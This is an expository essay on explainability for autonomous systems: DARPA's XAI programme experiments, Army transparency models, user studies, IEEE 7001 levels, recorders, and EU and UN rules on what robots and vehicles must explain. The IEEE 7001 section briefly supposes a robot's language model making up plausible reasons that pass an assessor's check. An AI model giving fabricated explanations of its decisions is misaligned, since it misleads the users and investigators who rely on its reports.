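*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective researchers, listed six things a user should be able to find out: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct its errors. A user can learn the first two from a record of one decision, but the other four require some knowledge of how the system behaves in general.

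DARPA divided the research into explainable models, the interfaces that present explanations to users, and the psychology of explanation. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, eleven teams each built a model and an interface. The twelfth, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology and produced Hoffman's questionnaires. Five of the eleven teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both, so six worked on autonomous systems:

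| Team leader | What the team tested or planned to test | Form of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Simulated cars, StarCraft II | Explanations chosen using a model of the user's beliefs |
| Charles River Analytics | Video games | Stories built from a causal model |
| UCLA | Robots in virtual reality, cars in a driving game | How the system read the scene, what would have happened otherwise and what it valued |
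| Oregon State University | Strategy games | Pictures and text for people testing the system |
| PARC | Simulated drones | Annotated maps and written comparisons |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Games, simulated cars, service robots | Descriptions of behaviour drawn from logs |

For the autonomy task, DARPA asked for explanations of high-level decisions and excluded the control of individual motors. An operator sent simulated drones on missions, reviewed explanations of their behaviour afterwards, and decided which future tasks to give them. The task is therefore more relevant to choosing and testing a machine than to supervising one during operation.

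Gunning and Aha also set out how the teams should test their systems. Participants would use the same system with full, partial or no explanations, and a conventional system would serve as a further comparison. If people do better with explanations than without them on the same system, the improvement comes from the explanations. Comparing the explainable system with the conventional one shows whether making a system explainable has drawbacks.

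### Reviewing a strategy game

The Oregon State team ran the experiment in which 124 people watched a program play a simple strategy game and saw reward bars, heat maps, both or neither as explanations. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, reports that only people who had both kinds of explanation described the program significantly better than people who had neither. Those who had both also reported a disproportionately high mental load.

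Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, describe what the team tried next. They suspected that people couldn't form a coherent mental model of the program because the program had no model of the game itself. For a modified version of StarCraft II, they therefore built a program that plans ahead. Every 30 seconds, it

1. scores the actions it could take, such as buying certain units, and can drop the weakest
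2. predicts the state of the game after each remaining action, allowing for what the opponent might do
3. looks further ahead from the predicted states
4. estimates how good the final states are and uses these estimates to choose an action.

The program chooses its action from a tree of these predictions, which makes the tree a built-in explanation. The complete tree is too large to read, so the display shows selected branches with a small picture of each predicted state.

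In a study with 22 students, half saw this tree and half saw the options of a program that didn't predict future states. Students with the tree made 48 statements about the program's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and students without it made 20. Ten of the eleven students with the tree made at least one such statement, compared with five of the other eleven. Students made more use of the tree than of the other program's options, but the counts don't measure whether their statements were correct.

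The team then noticed that participants also had to work out how to study the explanations, so it adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. In the version for AI, a person writes down what should happen in the next few rounds and then watches them. Next, the person describes what happened, studies the explanation, says why the program acted as it did and suggests improvements.

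In another experiment, two groups of experienced players looked for ten known flaws in the program's reasoning. Both had the same explanations, but only one followed the review procedure. That group filed an average of 13.2 problem reports per person, and the other group filed 6.3. It also found significantly more of the flaws, and a larger share of its reports were correct. A test engineer could use this procedure on recordings of a drone's flights, but it would be far too slow for an operator who has to take over.

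### Choosing between two drones

PARC's system, COGLE, explained simulated drones that carried supplies to army units in the mountains. For each mission, the user had to decide which of two AI-controlled drones was better. Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021), in *Explaining autonomous drones*, describe three kinds of explanation:

- **What:** a written comparison of what each drone did on the mission
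- **Why:** the abilities that accounted for the difference
- **Where:** a map marking risks along the flight paths, such as obstacles the user might have overlooked

The researchers ran counterfactual experiments to find out what each drone could do, so they had some evidence for the "why" explanations beyond the flight the user had just seen.

In the user study, participants chose a drone and then saw the explanation. The researchers wanted to know whether this would teach participants to choose better on later missions without help. The explanations had only a small effect, and participants didn't learn to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did.

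Stefik and colleagues conclude that explanations would be more useful before the decision. An operator would then only have to judge whether the drone's plan suits the current mission, which is easier than learning to evaluate any plan, but these explanations could lead to overreliance.

### A car that takes advice

The Berkeley team produced the network that wrote reasons for a car's actions in dashcam videos. The team later let users give a driving system advice as written rules. A passenger might tell the car to slow down near parked delivery vans because people often step out from behind them. In a 2021 summary in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the programme's second manager, Turek, reports that such advice made simulated driving safer and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone.

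Advice addresses the last of DARPA's six questions, how to correct an error, though the advice may itself be bad. A passenger who learns that a car keeps stopping for shadows still has to put up with it unless the behaviour can be changed.

### Results from 12,700 participants

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the other 10,800 worked alone, for example on a crowdsourcing website. Turek draws these conclusions:

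- People preferred systems that explained their decisions.
- Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them.
- They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were especially valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse.
- The results of a measurement could change over time.

The second and fourth conclusions fit the Minecraft experiment, in which experts lost time on explanations they didn't need. The third seems to conflict with studies in which explanations led people to accept wrong advice, but both can be true. When a system is wrong, an explanation helps most if it exposes the mistake and does the most harm if it persuades people to accept it.

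Turek's summary gives no effect sizes for these conclusions and doesn't separate studies of autonomous systems from studies of image classifiers and other data-analysis software. The conclusions are therefore more useful for deciding what designers should test than for estimating how much a drone operator would benefit.

Results from the programme also cast doubt on its assumption that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain. The Berkeley team's Guided Zoom method checks whether an image classifier is relying on the same kind of visual evidence as it did in training, and corrects its answer if necessary. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on pictures of aircraft. These gains are modest and come from still images, so they don't show that making a drone explainable would improve how it flies.

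### What the programme didn't achieve

DARPA had planned to finish by testing all the teams' systems on common problems, but dropped this plan in favour of trying many approaches in different settings. The programme therefore did not show whether PARC's maps would have helped Oregon State's players more than the search tree did. The US Naval Research Laboratory, which ran the evaluation, instead developed a system for scoring the quality of each team's user study. A well-designed study could score highly even if the explanations it tested were useless.

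The psychology team was also supposed to turn theories of explanation into a computer model that could predict which explanations would work. This proved too ambitious, and the team instead delivered descriptive models of how explanations affect users. Developers therefore still had to test each new explanation on people.

The programme found no single method of explanation that suited everyone. Its managers compared the problem to that of a doctor, who explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. They thought software that could adapt to such a range of users was well beyond the technology of 2021. They also found it hard to get computer scientists and psychologists to work together, although the teams that did so were the most effective. The programme published a toolkit containing its code, papers and lessons.

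### The US Army's three levels

A few years earlier, Army researchers had begun with the operator's needs. The Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) set out a model of what a machine should tell its operator. The model follows Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand it and anticipate what will happen next. It also draws on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) framework.

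The messages in this example are invented:

| Level | Content | Message from a supply robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and plan | "I'm taking the northern path to the meeting point." |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | "The southern path is flooded." |
| 3 | Expected results and uncertainty | "I'll probably arrive ten minutes late, with half my battery left." |

The explanations that BDI agents and behaviour trees produce mostly belong to the second level. The third can matter more to an operator, who may accept the reason for a detour but still need to know that the robot will be late in order to send another. A system doesn't have to provide every level. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence research organisation, Bhaskara (2017) notes that an operator in a hurry may need only the plan and its expected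 result.

### Experiments based on the model

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three lines of experiments. In the first, participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Icons on a display showed the robot's plan, its main reason and the expected outcome. People understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display showed all three than when it left out the expected outcome, and their workload didn't rise. Adding the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit.

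In the second, software called RoboLeader suggested route changes for a convoy of vehicles. Some participants learned only that it recommended a change. Others also saw a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third group saw the reason and the age of the report, such as "1 hour". When participants had no other information about the new route, seeing the reason alone led them to make better choices and accept fewer suggestions uncritically. Adding the age of the report removed this benefit, perhaps because people didn't know how to interpret it, for example whether an hour-old report of fog was still a reason to change route.

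Participants who chose worse also reported more trust in RoboLeader.

A second experiment gave participants information about both routes, and the reasons didn't improve their choices. They seemed to harm people who said they tended to be complacent about automation. The reasons had apparently helped earlier because they filled a gap in what participants knew.

In the third line of experiments, software proposed two plans for a group of uncrewed vehicles and recommended one. Bhaskara reports that participants accepted correct recommendations about 76% of the time when they saw only the plans, 87% when they also saw the reasons, and 89% when they saw the software's uncertainty as well. The last two figures didn't differ significantly. In a repeat of the experiment with a different display, participants performed best when the software showed its uncertainty, but they took longer to decide.

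Many of these participants were students acting as operators, so the results show how people handle an unfamiliar display. Trained crews might well need less information or cope with more.

### Do operators need the reasons or the recommendation?

In those experiments, reasons always accompanied a recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated reasons from recommendations. The researchers consulted Australian defence specialists about the displays and had 142 students each complete 120 missions. For each mission, the student chose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could detect them. Route conditions such as traffic changed these values. The software recommended a vehicle in half of the missions.

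One group received no further help. A second saw the software's final value for each factor, and a third also saw how the software had calculated it. Suppose a vehicle needs 20 minutes to reach the search area and traffic adds 10. The second group would see a bar for 30 minutes, and the third would also see a traffic symbol and "20 + 10". If the software overlooked the traffic, the second group would see only a bar for 20 minutes, while the third could notice that the traffic symbol on the map was missing from the calculation.

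The extra information generally made people faster and reduced their workload, but it improved their choices significantly only when the software also recommended a vehicle. The researchers had expected it to help most when people had no recommendation. Recommendations made choices faster and more accurate, but also made people worse at noticing when the software's information was wrong.

Two earlier experiments with similar tasks found the same gains in speed and workload. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that more information also made people better at telling good advice from bad. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found that more information helped people accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice, which is what they need to do when a drone is about to make a mistake.

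The table compares the effects of adding information:

| Experiment | Information added | Accuracy | Response time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy, new route unknown | Reason | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Convoy, new route unknown | Reason and age of report | No gain | No clear change | No clear change |
| Two plans | Reasons and uncertainty | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
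| Two plans, repeated | Forecast and uncertainty | Higher | Slower | No clear change |
| Two vehicles, 2025 | Values or full calculation | Higher only with a recommendation | Faster | Lower |

Display design may explain the difference in speed. The 2025 experiment used graphs and symbols, while many earlier displays relied on text. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* attributes the faster decisions it reports to icons and graphics.

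*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military. It found that transparency tended to help without adding workload when people supervised machines or responded to their proposals, but the results varied with the task and the display.

In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia (2018) used an expert's spoken commentary on an autonomous system's behaviour to build a model that generates explanations. In an online study with operators, short explanations that listed several possible reasons worked best. Listing several possibilities at least shows the model's limits, since the expert was inferring the system's reasons from outside.

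### From explaining to knowing one's limits

DARPA's later programmes addressed questions that Explainable AI had left open. Competency-Aware Machine Learning, announced in 2019, aimed to build machines that could assess their own abilities and tell their human partners how well they can do a task under given conditions. For example, a drone might warn its operator before take-off that it has rarely flown in fog. That warning would answer "when do you fail?" more directly than an account of a past flight would.

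Turek's 2021 summary also introduced work on decisions that have no right answer, such as whom to treat first when there are too many casualties. Experts disagree about such cases, so researchers can't just count a system's mistakes. Turek proposed giving the same scenarios to a group of experts and to the system, describing how each decides, and calculating how closely the system matches the group. DARPA's In the Moment programme pursued this idea from 2022. A close match might justify giving the system more responsibility. However, it wouldn't explain any particular decision, because two decision-makers can make the same choices for different reasons.

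### Traceability and use in the field

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. One is that AI should be traceable, meaning that the relevant staff should understand the technology and how it was developed, and that its data sources, design and documentation should be open to audit. NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains a similar principle of "explainability and traceability".

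Traceability in this sense mostly concerns how people build and document a system. A well-documented drone could satisfy much of it without telling its operator why it turned. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, addresses the operator's needs more directly by calling for controls that trained operators can readily understand and clear feedback on the system's status. In the Army's model, status is first-level information, so this feedback needn't include the reason for an action.

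The public results of these projects are prototypes, simulator studies and a toolkit. They don't show whether any armed force had a drone or robot in service by 2026 that explains its decisions to its operator, and some relevant information may be secret. In May 2022, a year after the DARPA programme ended, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still described systems that learn and act on their own as "on the horizon". Charles River Analytics' *How to Trust AI on the Battlefield* reports that one of its researchers applied learned controllers with a built-in explainable structure to drone swarms in cities, but this was also research, done for another DARPA programme.

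## What do standards and laws require a system to explain?

When the hospital robot turns back from a blocked corridor, it can give a status message ("Changing route"), give a reason ("A bed is blocking the east corridor"), or store a record of the laser scan and the abandoned route. Binding rules mostly require status messages and records. Requirements for reasons appear mainly in voluntary standards and guidance, or in laws on decisions about people's rights, although EU machinery law also contains one.

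### IEEE 7001 and its levels for users

IEEE 7001-2021 is a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The engineering association IEEE published it in March 2022, and it is free to read, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022). It sets transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The middle column below summarises the levels for users as quoted in *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), and the last column applies them to the hospital robot.

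| Level | What users get | Hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or nothing | Staff have to guess why it turns back |
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works, with scenarios | A manual explains that the robot looks for another route when a corridor is blocked |
| 2 | Interactive training material | Nurses block a corridor in a simulation and watch what the robot does |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | A nurse asks, "Why did you just do that?" and hears that a bed is in the way |
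| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system does in a given situation | A nurse asks what the robot would do if the west corridor were blocked too |
| 5 | A continuous explanation adapted to the user and context | The robot tells the nurse about the delay and gives a technician the sensor readings |

A manufacturer can reach levels 1 and 2 without making the robot explain anything during operation. The user levels are not cumulative, so a robot could answer "why?" even if it doesn't come with a simulation. Winfield and colleagues apply the draft standard to a fictional vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals and conclude that it needs only levels 1 and 2, because it has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds. A delivery robot that changes its route has more to explain.

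A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups. A robot with a good manual and no other transparency could therefore comply, which is why Winfield and colleagues want manufacturers to state the level for each group.

The standard requires information to be truthful and relevant to the causes of the behaviour, but an assessor determines the level by checking whether the required feature is present. If the robot used a language model that made up plausible reasons, an assessor who only pressed the button might still award level 3. To find the problem, the assessor would have to remove the stated cause and rerun the decision.

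Designers have doubts about the levels too. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build automated systems, and only 10 said they were likely to provide a level 3 explanation. In interviews, 22 of the participants each judged one of the first three levels for a content-moderation or credit-scoring system. Four found the level appropriate, eleven found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven found it inappropriate. Several wanted to know how detailed an explanation should be, which the standard doesn't specify. Neither system was a robot, so people who build robots might judge the levels differently.

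### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would store what the robot sensed and relevant information about its internal state, so that investigators could later work out why it acted as it did. Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* argues that operating an autonomous system without such a recorder should be illegal.

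The levels for accident investigators in IEEE 7001 build on this idea. Suppose the hospital robot mistakes a reflection on the floor for a bed, turns back and hits a visitor. In the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, the recorder has to store more at each level:

- **Level 1:** the situation around the robot, which would show an empty corridor
- **Level 2:** time-stamped sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs, including the misleading laser scan
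- **Level 3:** high-level decisions, such as "take the west corridor", in a standard format
- **Level 4:** the reasons for those decisions, such as "east corridor blocked"

At level 5, the designers also supply software for viewing the data. An investigator with a level 4 record could compare the stated reason with the laser scan and the empty corridor, and so trace the detour to perception instead of planning.

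A behaviour tree can easily meet Level 4 by logging the check that failed, but a neural network may have no comparable reason to record. For a robot controlled by a neural network, complete sensor data and a copy of the software may be more useful, because engineers can use them to replay the event. In a hospital, recording everything would also capture patients, so designers have to limit what the recorder keeps and who can read it.

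### EASA's operational explainability

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, separates explanations for developers and investigators from "operational explainability", which is for people using a system at work, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. The second issue of its guidance on machine learning, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It makes several demands on explanations:

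- **Relevance:** the explanation should help the user judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate.
- **Timing:** it should come when the user needs it, with allowance for how urgent the situation is.
- **Level of detail:** it should suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise, with more detail available on request.

The developer also has to make sure that the explanation is valid. How much detail is useful can depend on how much time the user has. Software that proposes a detour could tell the pilot, "Storm ahead, turn left," and show the fuel calculation if asked. If another aircraft were seconds away, the instruction alone would be more useful.

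The guidance therefore recommends giving reasons, but it isn't law. EASA has since moved towards formal rules with NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the specifications cover explainability and human oversight, and classify systems by how much authority they have. EASA planned a second proposal to link this general framework to existing aviation rules. Until such rules take effect, a manufacturer's duties come from existing aviation law.

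### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone programs used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and education, and others are part of regulated products. The duties that matter most here are:

- **Instructions for use (Article 13):** suppliers must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks, and how to interpret its output. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can provide to help explain its output.
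- **Human oversight (Article 14):** the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against overreliance, and override or stop the system.
- **Logging (Article 12):** the system must automatically record events.
- **Explanation of individual decisions (Article 86):** a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision that it based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful.

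Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions such as the rejection of a job application. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only stand-alone systems in the areas listed by the Act, and it excludes those that manage critical infrastructure, including road traffic. It therefore doesn't entitle a passenger to an explanation of why an autonomous car braked.

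An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed most of these duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

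The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act has not been postponed, but the rules that define a high-risk system have, so the right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. In the meantime, EU data protection law still entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some fully automated decisions.

### Which of these duties reach a robot?

The AI Act lists regulated products in two groups. Its high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices. For products in Section B, including cars, aircraft and many drones, most of the Act doesn't apply directly, and lawmakers have to work its requirements into the laws for each sector.

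The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The hospital delivery robot is probably machinery, so its manufacturer now mainly has to follow the EU's Machinery Regulation. A surgical robot that counts as a medical device stays in Section A.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, comes close to giving operators a right to hear a robot's reasons. Where relevant, machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy must communicate their planned actions to operators in an understandable way, for example what they are going to do and why. Their control systems must also allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded. It is less clear whether the communication requirement covers a robot whose software stopped learning before it was sold. That requirement is also meant for operators,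 so it may not help a visitor who meets the robot in a corridor.

The European Commission is due to add the AI Act's technical requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a further legal act. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers can meanwhile use suitable technical standards written for the AI Act, and the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements still apply in full.

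### What an automated vehicle must tell its user

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules are split into two documents because countries belong to different treaties. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. A notification dated 30 July gives those countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object.

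The other document is a global technical regulation, which each country has to write into its own law. The United States is one of the countries considering it, and its road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for public comments in *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). As of March 2026, the United States had no federal regulation of this kind for automated driving, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

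The new rules contain several duties to inform users:

- When someone tries to switch on automated driving, the vehicle must immediately show whether this has worked, as Sidley reports from the draft.
- Users must receive clear guidance on how the system works and what its limits are, according to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.
- A user who may have to take over needs continuous information. A proposed explanatory note published by GlobalAutoRegs suggests warning lights, ambient lighting or a change in the dashboard's colour.

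A manufacturer can do all this without explaining any manoeuvre. The rider who saw "sensor lost" in a driverless taxi received a status message but still didn't know whether it mattered.

The rules on records are more demanding. The vehicle must store data about automated driving, investigators must be able to retrieve it in standard formats, and the manufacturer must provide information on how to interpret it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal to make the vehicle save camera images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a triggering event. The images would show the ball in the road, but not whether the planner had responded to it.

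Older UN rules cover cars that still need a driver. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) deals with driver assistance, where the driver remains responsible, and requires warnings if the driver stops paying attention. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to record each request for the driver to take over and its cause, but only in very broad categories such as a system failure or an unplanned event. The recorded cause is meant for investigators.

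The table compares the main instruments:

| Instrument | Legal force | Reason for an action | Status message | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary | From user level 3 | Warnings for the public at some levels | At all investigator levels above 0 |
| EASA guidance | Not binding | Yes, where the user needs one | Yes, including warnings of unsafe conditions | Yes |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly from December 2027 or August 2028 | For certain decisions about people | Enough information for oversight | Yes |
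| Machinery Regulation | From January 2027 | Yes, for some machines where relevant | Yes, planned actions | Yes, for safety-related decisions |
| New UN driving rules | Awaiting entry into force or national adoption | Not among the duties above | Yes | Yes |

### Would testing protect users better?

The new UN rules rely mainly on evidence of safe driving. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this in a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, which an authority or assessor can review.

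Some researchers think evidence from testing protects people better than explanations do. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions, and recommended thorough validation instead. The argument arguably applies even more strongly to driverless taxis. Thorough validation protects passengers even when they are asleep. An explanation doesn't help them prevent a crash, because they can't steer, and a false one may persuade them to stay in an unsafe car.

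The main difficulty is that serious accidents are rare. If a fleet has a true rate of *r* deaths per mile, the probability that it drives *n* miles without one is about

e^(−*rn*)

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this kind of calculation to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse, a fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death, because a fleet with the US rate would have only a 5% chance of doing so. A large fleet can drive that far, but the result applies to the software it used, and an update may change how the cars behave. Simulations and track tests need fewer miles, but they cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

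A system can also get good results despite a fault. CW-Net's test car stopped for the cyclist every time, so it would have passed a test that counted collisions. The explanations gave the safety driver reason to doubt that the planner was responding to the cyclist, and further analysis showed that only the emergency brake had prevented a crash. Engineers could also have discovered this by testing the planner separately, but they would have needed a reason to do so.

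For a passenger with no controls, I would expect testing to prevent far more injuries than explanations.

A vehicle's safety depends partly on what its safety drivers and remote operators do. If a manufacturer counts on a safety driver to step in, its safety case should include tests of whether drivers who see the car's messages take over when they need to and not otherwise.
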